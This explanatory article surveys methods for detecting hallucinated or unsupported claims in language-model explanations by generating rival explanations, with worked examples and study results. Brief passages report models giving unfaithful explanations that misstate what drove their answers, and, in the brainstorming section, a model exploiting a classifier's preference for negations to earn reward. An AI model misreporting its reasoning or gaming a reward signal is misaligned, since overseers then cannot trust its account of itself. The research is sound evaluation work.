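# Checking language-model explanations for hallucination by generating counter-arguments

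## Unsupported explanations and the idea of testing them against rivals

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. They often give reasons for their answers. These reasons make up the model's explanation, whether the model writes them before the answer (a "chain of thought") or after it. People use explanations to decide how far to trust an answer, but a fluent explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. One group of methods checks for errors by comparing the explanation with a rival. The same model, or a second program, generates another explanation of the same facts or an argument against the original, and some procedure then decides whether to accept the original.

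An explanation consists of claims, which are single statements that can each be checked separately. A hallucination is a claim that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. A claim that does not follow from that evidence is unsupported even if it happens to be true, and the definition deliberately includes such claims.

*The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, Musi and Palmieri's pilot study for a September 2024 workshop, similarly distinguishes errors of content from errors of inference. They had GPT-4 choose between two job applicants or two loan applicants and justify the choice in three sentences, using an analogy, cause and effect or a counterfactual. They counted a justification as a hallucination if it contradicted the applicants' data, made no sense or did not use the intended kind of reasoning. With the applicants' data in the prompt,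 they found hallucinations in 23% of the hiring justifications and 7% of the loan justifications, or about seven and two out of thirty runs each. The model is now several generations old, so the distinction is more useful today than the rates.

### Four faults in one explanation

Suppose someone tells a model that a desktop computer will not start, and that no light comes on and no fan turns when they press the button. The model answers that the power supply, which converts mains current for the rest of the machine, has failed.

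The explanation may contain a false fact: the model writes that the manufacturer recalled this power supply last year, and no recall took place.

A claim may also be true without enough evidence to support it. Suppose the model writes that the power supply is dead because the machine is dark and silent, and a repair shop later confirms this. An unplugged cable would also have left the machine dark and silent, so nothing the user had reported favoured a dead power supply over an unplugged cable.

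A model can also give a wrong reason for a true conclusion. Suppose it correctly identifies a dead power supply but attributes the failure to dust and overheating, when a surge on the mains destroyed it. The user replaces the supply and cleans the fan, but the next surge destroys the new supply.

Finally, the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what led the model to its answer. The model cites the silent fan, but its answer depended on the user's passing remark that a friend suspected the power supply. Without that remark, it would have answered "check the cable".

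A counter-argument is a reason against a claim or against a step from evidence to conclusion. It is most effective against an unsupported claim, because naming another possibility that fits the same evidence is enough to show that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. If the claim is about why a machine failed, this can be done without opening the machine. A counter-argument works against a wrong reason if the rival cause explains something the stated cause doesn't, such as why a router on the same socket died the same evening. False facts are harder to counter. If an explanation cites a product recall, replying "There was no recall" only contradicts it, and somebody has to look the recall up.

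Counter-arguments of this kind cannot detect unfaithfulness, because they only address what is wrong with the computer. The silent fan may be a good reason to suspect the power supply, and may survive every objection, without having played any part in how the model produced its answer.

### Explanations that misreport the model

Finding an unfaithful explanation requires an experiment on the model, in which one changes whatever the explanation names, reruns the model and checks whether the answer changes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, did this with dates. They asked recent models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and why. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that it was older than language models. The researchers then replaced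 every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. For Opus 5.5 and two other leading models, at most four of the 190 verdicts changed on either question (who had the ideas, who wrote the prose), no more than when the researchers reran the prompt unchanged. The date was among the stated reasons but had almost no effect on the verdicts, and arguing about the date would not have revealed this. The result does not prove that any single explanation was unfaithful, since a model can list a reason without calling it decisive.

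A more direct test is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studies these counterfactual explanations, such as "if the patient's blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk". It uses three small tables, each containing every combination of a few features. In the first, the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, given their age and education. In the second, it predicts whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The third concerns heart disease and uses age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each table has between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, few enough to collect a model's prediction on every row and find exactly where its answers flip.

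They then asked the model to alter each case so that its own prediction would change, and submitted the altered case in a fresh conversation. The altered case is valid if the prediction does change. It is minimal if no smaller alteration would have done the job. For the second property they computed an excess distance,

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where z is the original case, z′ the model's proposal, z* the nearest case that really flips the prediction, and d a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the table.

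The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. With no further instruction, they mostly produced valid alterations that were far too large. o3 flipped its prediction every time, but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, a safe choice that doesn't show where the boundary between cheap and expensive lies. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes too small to flip the prediction, and average validity on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. Even then, they found an exact minimal alteration in only 14.9% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

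Unstable predictions do not seem to explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question fifty times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed alterations failed under all fifty wordings. The tables are artificial, and newer models have since replaced all seven tested. But the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score, nor any gain from extra reasoning, so a newer model must be tested before anyone assumes it does better.

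Earlier the same year, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran a similar test in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, using seven open models and six datasets of ordinary text. When the models revised film reviews to change their own verdict on the sentiment, six of the seven succeeded at least 84% of the time. On school mathematics problems, most succeeded in under 10% of cases. In one failure, Llama 3.1 70B had correctly answered 16 and had to revise the problem so that its answer became 25. It changed a 2 to a 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when it solved the revised problem. Failures like this reflect poor arithmetic as well as poor self-knowledge.

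They found that agreement on the mathematics problems rose sharply when the original answer and the request for a revision stayed in the conversation, from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B. A model that can see what it is supposed to conclude tends to conclude it, so in any check that has a model examine itself under these conditions, its agreement with itself is weak evidence.

### How often the stated facts are false

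False facts are easier to count. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the people behind anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, and to list the observations that led to each name. They collected 20,000 explanations, one from each of four models (Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) for each of 5,000 reviews. Argon then extracted 8,448 candidate claims about the outside world from the 107,645 observations in these explanations. Few observations contained such claims because most describe the review itself or speculate about its writer.

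Argon, now with access to Google Search, checked 5,477 of these claims, drawn from 2,000 reviews. It labelled 5,192 as supported and 161 (about 3%) as contradicted, found too little evidence for 61, and could not assess 63. Because so few claims were contradicted, a check that flags claims freely will mostly flag true ones.

One weakness of the count is that Argon extracted and checked the claims, even though 2,596 of the 8,448 candidates came from its own explanations. A model that gets a researcher's career wrong might also misread a search result in a way that supports the error, and the procedure as described includes no human check of the labels. Another weakness is that the claims all come from a single task, in which the typical outside claim is about a researcher's work or habits. Results could be better or worse for medical or legal explanations.

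The count leaves out whether the answers were right, which matters more than its margin of error. On the full set of 15,136 reviews, Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer 48.8% of the time, Argon 37.7%, Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek 5.4%. Most of the answers were wrong, even though nearly all of the outside facts that Argon checked were right. A fact-checker who went claim by claim would have passed most of these explanations. It would have been better to check whether the same facts fit another reviewer equally well.

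### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

Someone who infers from a dark machine that its power supply is dead is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, gives his schema: someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect A.

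The conclusion can only be a suspicion. The argument would be a fallacy if it were treated as a deduction, because many different explanations (A) can lead to the same observation (C). In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the standard example of a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain.

Peirce wavered over whether abduction covers only forming hypotheses or also choosing between them. Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper emphasised the choice. In what he called inference to the best explanation, one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any competitor does. He mentioned simplicity, plausibility, explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc additions as criteria but did not develop them. Peter Lipton later described the process as two stages, generating a limited set of plausible candidates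 and then selecting the best. Floridi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a missing laptop and footprints by the window. A burglar could have taken the laptop, or a friend could have borrowed it and left through the window. A broken lock favours the burglar explanation, but a later message of apology from the friend favours the other.

Probability theory gives one way to make the comparison exact, though philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation reduces to it. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and evidence e, Bayes' theorem yields

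P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The first ratio on the right compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and the second compares how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. A loose cable and a dead power supply both make a dark, silent computer almost certain, so the first ratio is close to 1. The evidence that seemed to point to the power supply therefore barely affects the comparison, which depends on the prior odds. If, to use invented figures, thirty out of a hundred dark, silent computers have a loose cable and ten have a dead power supply, the cable is three times as likely to be the cause.

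The same figures illustrate the standing objection to the method, that one can choose only among the explanations one has thought of. The cable is three times as likely as the power supply, but it is still the wrong answer for seventy machines in a hundred, sixty of which have a fault that nobody listed. One cannot tell this from the ratio. The usual defences are to search harder for candidates, to require that the winner be good and not merely better than the rest, and to allow "none of these" as a verdict. These help, but they cannot show that the list is complete, so the test shows only that an explanation is better than the rivals it was compared with.

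Whether language models perform abduction at all is in dispute. Floridi and colleagues hold that models produce plausible hypotheses out of learned word associations and do not test them against reality, unless someone attaches another system that does. They also grant that models choose well, often at close to human level, when a test lists the candidates. This is roughly the opening that a check by rivals exploits. It puts alternatives in front of a system that would otherwise have stopped at its first plausible story. (Generating rivals for the same observation to see whether one defeats the original also goes by the name counter-abduction, which some researchers have turned into a formal criterion.)

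### Reasons against one's own answer

Psychologists tried this remedy on people long before anyone tried it on machines. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases in social judgment to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, which Francis Bacon had already noted. They reasoned that people prompted to consider the opposite should show less bias, and tested this in two parallel experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

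Four years earlier, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had looked at a narrower effect, on how sure people are of their answers. A person is well calibrated if, for example, seven in ten of the answers they call 70% certain are correct, but most people are not well calibrated. In the studies the paper reviews, answers that people called 90% certain were right about 75% of the time, and answers they called completely certain were right about 80% of the time. The researchers suspected that people look mainly for evidence supporting the answer they have already picked.

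In their first experiment, 68 volunteers (after exclusions) answered general-knowledge questions with two options each, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely they were to be right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason. Calibration was markedly better on the questions where they listed reasons, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers that people called at least 90% certain.

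A second experiment, with 200 people, separated the effects of supporting and contradicting reasons. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason that supported it, another wrote a reason that contradicted it, and the rest wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, which Koriat and colleagues took to mean that people already produce one unprompted. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration significantly, though less than the full table had. Writing one of each gave a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

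That last result surprised the researchers, and the reasons people had written suggest an explanation. In the group that wrote one of each, the contradicting reason was often a mere qualification of the supporting one. People asked only for a contradicting reason had to find something independent, and found it hard: the researchers dropped 11 of the 66 from the main analysis because they had written mostly supporting reasons. (The improvement stayed significant with the eleven included.)

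Later research on overconfidence also supports this. *Known Unknowns* (2015) refers to many findings that people focus on evidence for the hypothesis they are considering and neglect its alternatives. For a check on language models, the 1980 experiments suggest asking for the objection alone rather than for a balanced list. They also give reason for modest expectations, because in the second experiment the contradicting reason improved the match between confidence and accuracy but changed the share of correct answers only slightly. The participants were searching their own memories, whereas a program generates objections on request, so the parallel justifies testing the method on models but doesn't show that it works on them.

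### The check, step by step

The checks differ considerably in their details, but most share a basic structure, which the example of the computer that will not start illustrates. The user has reported that the power button does nothing, no lights come on and the fan does not spin. The model gives this explanation: "The power supply has failed, because the machine shows no sign of life and supplies of this type often fail after three years."

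The check begins by extracting the claims. "The machine shows no sign of life" repeats what the user reported. "Supplies of this type often fail after three years" is a general claim that someone could look up. "The power supply has failed" is the conclusion. The check also needs to examine the step from the first two statements to the conclusion, which is implied by the word "because". That step is the weak point here, and a program that only collects statements will miss it.

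The next step is to generate rival explanations. For example, the prompt might tell the model to assume that the power supply is fine and give the most likely other reason the machine is dead. One possible answer is that the cable has come out of the wall. Given the lesson about context, this request should go in a fresh conversation that includes the user's report but not the model's original verdict. The whole check depends on this step because a weak rival lets a bad explanation through.

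A judge (a formula, a model or a person) then scores the original explanation against the rival. Both explain the dead button, the dark lights and the still fan. An unplugged cable is a common accident, while a failed power supply requires a part to have broken. The three-year failure rate, if it is true, makes a broken supply somewhat less surprising, but it isn't evidence about whether this machine is plugged in. The rival is at least as good on the evidence so far.

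The last step is to flag the explanation or revise it. "The power supply has failed" should be flagged as unsupported rather than false, since nobody has shown that it is false. A revised explanation would state that no power seems to be reaching the machine, that a loose cable or a failed power supply could be the cause, and that the user should look at the cable first because it is easy to check. If the cable is firmly in place and a lamp works in the same socket, that rules out the loose cable and makes a failed power supply more likely. Even then, a broken power button, which neither explanation mentioned, would fit everything the user has seen.

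## Generating the rival explanation

The way a program obtains rival explanations limits what the check can catch. For example, if the check doesn't include a broken power button among the possible explanations, no scoring rule can select it.

The simplest way is to ask again. The program puts the same question to the model D times, with some randomness in the sampling, and computes how often the original answer comes back:

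c = (number of samples that repeat the original answer) / D.

One way to generate rivals is to ask the model the same question several times. If seven out of ten answers blame the power supply, the share that agree, c, is 0.7 and the other three answers are the rivals. This method, called self-consistency, needs only the question, but it produces rivals only when the model's answers differ, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times scores 1 and produces none.

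A program can also show the model its answer and ask for reasons against it. The experiments by Koriat and colleagues support asking people for the objection alone. However, an objection to "the power supply has failed" doesn't have to name another cause, so a model can answer with little more than a denial.

One way to generate rival explanations is to ask the model to justify every candidate answer. The program gives the model the question and a list of answers, such as "power supply", "cable" and "power button", and the model writes an argument for each one. This produces a complete explanation for every answer on the list, but someone has to supply the list.

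Another method works on single claims. The program changes one detail, such as the year of a recall from 2023 to 2021, and compares the model's confidence in the two versions. This only tests whether the model can distinguish its own claim from a similar false one, and the altered claim doesn't explain anything.

### Arguing for and against every option

*Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) had models argue about each possible answer and then choose the one with the strongest argument. In one version, the model writes an argument for and an argument against each option, then ranks the options by these pairs. In the other, it states an assumption under which each option would be correct and ranks the assumptions by how feasible they are. For the dead computer, "loose cable" assumes only that nobody has pushed the plug in firmly, while "failed power supply" assumes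 a sound cable, a live socket and a broken part.

They ran both versions on nine models, including Qwen2 1.5B (the smallest), Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, and nine datasets covering common sense, social bias, logical fallacies and other tasks. The baselines were a plain prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. At least one version beat chain of thought in 47 of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, and beat both baselines in 38. These counts somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because a win by either version counted.

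The gains were most consistent on IBM-30K, where the model rates the quality of arguments. For each of the nine models, at least one version beat both baselines. However, the paper prints identical IBM-30K scores for Llama 3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B under all four prompts, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, arguing for and against each option lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 82.5% to 80.3% and Llama 3 70B's from 79.9% to 75.3%.

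TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own answers, its score rose from 66.2% with the plain prompt to 91.9%, but when it chose among given options, its score fell from 66.1% to 56.4%. The rise is hard to trust because GPT-4o mini also graded the written answers, including its own.

The average gain over the plain prompt was 4.7 percentage points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, 4.9 for those the researchers grouped at 7 to 8 billion, and 0.45 for the largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models can argue convincingly for wrong options, while small models' arguments for them are weak enough to be rejected. If so, checking an explanation against rivals may become less useful as models improve, unless the judge improves too. The evidence for this is thin, because the largest group contained only two models and, as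 the researchers also point out, strong models needed less help. They propose having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, but leave this to later work.

### Justifying every candidate before trusting one

In the other main study of this kind, *Think Twice Before Trusting*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the model's original answer and use the rival explanations to decide how far to trust it. They argue that models are biased towards their own output, so a check that only looks at answers the model has generated will share the bias.

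The method first prompts the model to justify each candidate answer as the correct one. It then puts all the justifications into a second prompt, which requests the most likely answers with a probability for each. The probability of the original answer is its trust score. Suppose the model's original answer was the power supply but, given the justifications for every candidate, it assigns 0.5 to the cable, 0.35 to the power supply and 0.15 to the power button. The trust score is then 0.35. Because the scores depend on the order of the justifications, the method shuffles them, repeats the second prompt and averages the results.

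Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GLM-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro with six datasets. In IMDB and Flipkart, the model judges whether a review is positive. In SNLI and HANS, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. CommonsenseQA and PIQA test common sense. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The results for GPT-3.5 were as follows.

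| Dataset | Asking again | Best guesses with probabilities | Several differently worded prompts | Ordinary chains of thought in place of justifications | A justification for every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 65.5 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 72.4 | 87.9 |
| Flipkart | 71.4 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| SNLI | 63.3 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| HANS | 56.0 | 53.3 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 69.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
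| PIQA | 78.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two columns. Both final prompts contained the same number of pieces of reasoning, but in the second-last column the model had written them as ordinary chains of thought, which could support any answer. AUROC was 2 to 16 points lower in that column on all six datasets. So the benefit came from making the model argue for answers it would not have chosen, not just from adding more text to the prompt.

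Shuffling the order of the original explanation and its rival mattered almost as much. Without shuffling, AUROC fell by 12 points on IMDB and by 7 to 10 on Flipkart, SNLI and HANS. The results of a check that uses a fixed order may therefore reflect that order.

On HANS and PIQA, the method did worse than using several differently worded prompts. With GLM-4 on CommonsenseQA, justifying every candidate scored 72.5, while sampling repeated chains of thought scored 83.1. All three models are old, and the scores measure the answers, so a high score does not mean that the explanation is sound.

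### Altering one detail of a claim

Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, starts from the claims in a model's answer. For each claim, the program writes several false versions, called probes. A factual probe changes a name or attribute, so that Newton develops the theory of relativity. A temporal probe has the Second World War end in 1944. A quantitative probe gives the human heart three chambers, and a logical probe turns "rain causes wet streets" into "wet streets cause rain". The program then obtains the model's confidence in the claim, Conf(s), and in each probe c from the set C(s), and averages the gaps:

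Sensitivity(s) = (1 / |C(s)|) × Σ |Conf(s) − Conf(c)|.

A model with reliable information should assign high confidence to the true version of a claim and low confidence to the false ones. Similar confidence in both suggests that the model hallucinated the claim.

One of Feng's examples is "The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km", with a probe that replaces the Nile with the Amazon. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's confidence is 0.70 in the original and 0.65 in the probe, a gap of 0.05. If three more probes give gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, the sensitivity is the average of the four gaps, 0.40 / 4 = 0.10, which is low and counts against the claim. For a well-known fact, such as World War II ending in 1945, the gap might be 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94.

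Feng used four probes per claim and tested the method on 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, 200 factual statements and 50 known hallucinations by GPT-4. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that are flagged. Probing scored 0.816, compared with 0.786 for self-consistency, 0.774 for SelfCheckGPT (which compares a text with further samples), 0.752 for checking against outside sources and 0.721 for asking the model directly for its confidence. Leaving out the factual probes lowered the score most, by 0.042. Feng reports consistent improvements with GPT-4, Claude 3 and PaLM 2.

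These results need caution because the test sets are small and Feng chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, one of the datasets used for testing. The Nile example is also inconsistent. The text attributes the flag to minimal sensitivity, but the table of examples gives the claim a sensitivity of 0.72, which under the formula should indicate solid knowledge.

The formula has a weakness that could produce such a result. It assumes that the original claim is true and the probes are false, but a check for hallucinations will often start from a false claim. In another of Feng's examples, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988", changing the year to 1989 produces a true probe. A model that has learned the date might give 0.03 to the original and 0.97 to the probe, and the gap of 0.94 would be as large as for the end of the war. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, a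 false claim given low confidence can score the same as a true claim given high confidence. Keeping the sign would separate them. It isn't clear whether this affected the published results, since the final score also uses the variance of the confidences, and Feng does not specify how to weight the two.

An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by altering the question. They used pairs that people had edited just enough to change the right answer, as when a favourable film review becomes an unfavourable one. If GPT-3.5 gives both versions the same answer, at least one answer must be wrong. With two possible answers, the adjusted score for the original is then

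c = ½ × [c₁ + (1 − c₂)],

where c₁ is the model's score for its answer to the original and c₂ its score for the same answer to the edited version. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 become ½ × (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.55. If the two answers differ, as they should, the adjusted score is the plain average, 0.85. The adjustment separated right from wrong answers better than the unadjusted scores did, mainly by lowering the scores of wrong answers. But it relies on a person to confirm that the edit changes the right answer, and people rarely have such pairs to hand. That is why Li and colleagues turned to justifications.

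### When the true explanation never comes up

Most of this evidence comes from tests that list the possible answers, whereas someone diagnosing a dead computer has no such list. On CommonsenseQA, the right answer is always among the options, so the model only has to argue for it. Salimi and colleagues point out that much research on abduction has the same limitation, because it treats the task as choosing from a fixed set.

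For open questions, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy had the model write candidate answers first. They reasoned that a model with enough knowledge to answer a question should include the answer among its candidates. That is plausible for a factual question, but less so for a diagnosis, where someone may know that power buttons break and still not think of a broken button as the cause.

*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task closer to the real one. Given a changed situation, the model must write a new hypothesis that is plausible and consistent with the change. *Enhancing Update Statement Generation by Modeling Hypothesis Probability in Defeasible NLI* (Abdolmaleki, Hoste and Lefever) gives a simple example of how a new fact can undermine a hypothesis. A man on a boat may be sailing, but this is less likely if the boat has a motor.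 A good rival hypothesis would be that he is motoring across the lake.

A human expert annotated the items in the 2026 test set, and the researchers added counter-hypotheses from two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They report that even these models had "notable limitations" at the task. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the result doesn't show how well newer models do the task, but it is a reason to test them on it.

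A single good rival may not be enough if several explanations fit the facts. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates whole sets of hypotheses. It uses problems with a finite set of valid explanations and treats the model as drawing samples from that set. Researchers can then count the valid explanations the model leaves out, which is impossible for most real diagnoses.

A more recent test, in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), uses cases in which earlier researchers had reported the cause of an AI model's odd behaviour. A model receives a description of the behaviour and lists its five best hypotheses, ten times. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges how far down the list the reported cause first appears. This is the right kind of measurement for checking an explanation against rivals, because it separates failing to think of the cause from failing to choose it. But the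 reported cause is a conclusion from earlier research, so a model that lists a better explanation gets no credit for it.

The paper also argues that coming up with a hypothesis is not always the hard part. People who audit a model often already suspect the right explanation, for example that the model has noticed it is being tested, and use their tools to confirm it. In such cases the useful skill is telling a true hypothesis from a false one. That may hold for specialists who have a few familiar explanations to consider, but a user who asks why a computer won't start may have no hypothesis at all.

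### Rivals that are irrelevant or invented

Even a model that produces alternatives freely may produce poor ones. In *Less Likely Brainstorming*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained models to suggest hypotheses that people would find relevant but less likely, hoping to help doctors look beyond their first diagnosis. The models were versions of BART with about 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

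In one task, a model read two events and wrote a hypothesis about what happened between them. For example, Riley went to the store with her mother, and the next day she wore her cowboy boots to school. The obvious hypothesis is that her mother bought her the boots. Human raters judged that a model trained only on less likely hypotheses still wrote likely ones 42% of the time, and that only 15% of its outputs were both relevant and less likely. The study's training method, which teaches the model to contrast likely with less likely hypotheses, raised that share to 20%.

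A competing method, Quark, rewarded the model whenever a classifier judged a hypothesis unlikely. It reached 21%, but 51% of its outputs contradicted the story, and 43 out of 100 contained "didn't" or "not". Tang and colleagues suspect that the classifier favoured negations and that the model learned to exploit this. A check that rewards disagreement with the original explanation could likewise produce rivals that deny it without offering an alternative.

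The second task used reports of brain scans. A typical prompt gave a sign that was missing from the scan, and the model had to name the diagnosis this made unlikely. Three models wrote five interpretations apiece for each of 30 sets of findings. A neurologist rated these and the radiologists' original wording without knowing which was which, and also recorded whether each interpretation mentioned findings that were not in the report. These hallucinations appeared in 23.3%, 30.0% and 33.3% of the three models' interpretations, compared with 6.6% of the radiologists'.

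The researchers' own method had the highest hallucination rate and also produced the most suggestions that were relevant without being obvious. It hallucinated in only five more outputs out of 150 than the next model, so the result doesn't prove that originality causes hallucination. Many hallucinations were a sensible diagnosis followed by a made-up finding, as in "intracranial abscess although this is limited by the presence of significant soft tissue swelling". Tang and colleagues think a simple rule could remove most of them. Such a rule would not help much with models whose hallucinations are more varied.

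Lawyers routinely argue against a given position, so law is a natural place to look for invented counter-arguments. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) built an automated test of three-step legal exchanges, in which one side argues from earlier cases, the other replies and the first side answers the reply. The test measures whether the model invents anything, uses the relevant features of the cases, and abstains when it should. They conclude that models need to get better at abstaining before anyone relies on them for serious legal argument. A model used to check explanations needs the same ability, because there may be no good argument against a correct, well-supported explanation, and the model should then say so instead of making one up.

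*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (April 2026) shows how much a model may invent when it writes legal arguments. An annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in model-written answers. When o3 received no example answers, 236 of its 681 mentions (34.7%) were hallucinated. With examples, the share was 30.8%. Precedents were hallucinated much more often than laws (66.9% against 14.8%), which matters here because a legal counter-argument usually needs a precedent. However, the answers were essays rather than counter-arguments, and o3 dates from 2025.

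None of these studies measures how often the leading models of late 2026 invent facts when they argue against a claim. The closest figure is from Desai and colleagues, who found that about 3% of the outside claims checked were contradicted, but those models were explaining their own answers. The rate could be higher for counter-arguments, because a model asked to argue against a true claim may have no true evidence to use.

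If nobody thinks of the broken power button, a wrong explanation survives. An invented rival can also lead the judge to reject a correct explanation. For example, if the power supply really has failed but the model replies that a recent update disables the power button on this machine, a judge who cannot look up the update may believe the model. The program should therefore extract and check the rival's claims as it does the original's. It could also have the model write the rival from retrieved documents, so the judge would at least have something to compare it with.

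## Scoring rivals by how much each must assume

A rival explanation and the original may both fit the facts, as the loose cable and the dead power supply do, so a program still needs a way to compare them. One proposal is to measure how much each explanation assumes and prefer the one that assumes less. Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, bases a complete hallucination check on this idea, with counter-abduction as the last step. Two preprints preceded the journal article: Galitsky's *Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* (2025) and a version of the article itself, which Galitsky and Rybalov (2025) posted in December under the same title.

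The check targets explanations that are neat and plausible but wrong, even when the conclusion is true. In the recurring example, a model tells a gout patient that walking in cold seawater caused the disease. The patient does have gout, so checking only the conclusion would not reveal the error.

### Counting assumptions in bits

An efficient code gives short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. Something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to state, which is 1 bit for the result of a coin toss and about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand accident. The minimum description length principle applies this to explanations. It selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total

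L(H) + L(O | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(O | H) is the number needed to state the observation O once the hypothesis is assumed. A far-fetched hypothesis has a large L(H), and a hypothesis that leaves the observation surprising has a large L(O | H).

With the invented figures from the computer example, stating the cause takes 1.7 bits for a loose cable (30 machines in 100) and 3.3 bits for a dead power supply (10 in 100). L(O | H) is close to zero for both, since either would leave the machine dark. The cable's total is 1.6 bits shorter, which is the base-2 logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds in its favour. When the code lengths come from known probabilities, counting bits is Bayes' theorem on a logarithmic scale, so it ranks the explanations the same way. The method adds something new only when the probabilities are unknown and the code lengths have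 to come from another source.

Defining description length L(H) as −log₂ P(H) also gives "simple" an unusual meaning. "A ghost unplugged it" is a short sentence, but it needs a long code because it is so improbable. Galitsky lists simplicity, measured by description length, and plausibility, measured by prior probability, as separate virtues of an explanation, but this definition makes them the same quantity.

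### From a text to a verdict

Galitsky's program first splits the model's explanation into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses. A parser then marks each unit as a nucleus, which carries a main point, or a satellite, which supports or comments on one. These terms come from rhetorical structure theory, a linguistic account of how the parts of a text relate. Every unit gets a weight of up to 1. Nuclei weigh more than satellites, and a unit that gives evidence weighs more than one that gives background.

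The weights make an error in the central causal claim count for more than an error in an aside. This works for checking whether an explanation is coherent, but less well for checking whether it is safe, because a wrong dose in a subordinate clause can still harm the patient.

Next, the program measures how far each claim departs from the source, meaning the documents or facts that the explanation should rest on. The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Galitsky calls information gain:

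IG(R, S) = D_KL(P(·|R) ‖ P(·|S)) = Σₓ P(x|R) × log₂ [P(x|R) / P(x|S)].

S is the source, R is the model's response and x runs over the possible states of affairs. P(x|S) is the probability of x given the source, and P(x|R) is its probability if one believes the response. A second model, the auditor, estimates both. When the response only asserts a claim c, P(c|R) is 1 and the sum reduces to −log₂ P(c|S). A claim with a probability of 1/2 given the source therefore scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 scores about 10. A true claim can also score high if the source doesn't support it, which fits the definition of an unsupported claim.

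Galitsky illustrates the measure with YandexGPT, a Russian language model, which gave wrong names for the grandmothers of the poet Alexander Pushkin. The auditor assigns a false name a probability of about 0 given the source and about 1 given the response. Since log₂(1/0) is infinite, the program replaces the zero with a small floor value, and the claim scores more than 13 bits. Typical thresholds for a hallucination are 1 to 5 bits, so the program would flag the claim at any of them. But the size of the score mostly reflects the floor. For the same mistake, a floor of one in 8,192 gives 13 bits and a floor of one in a million gives 20. The choice of floor therefore affects the total when the program adds the score to other penalties.

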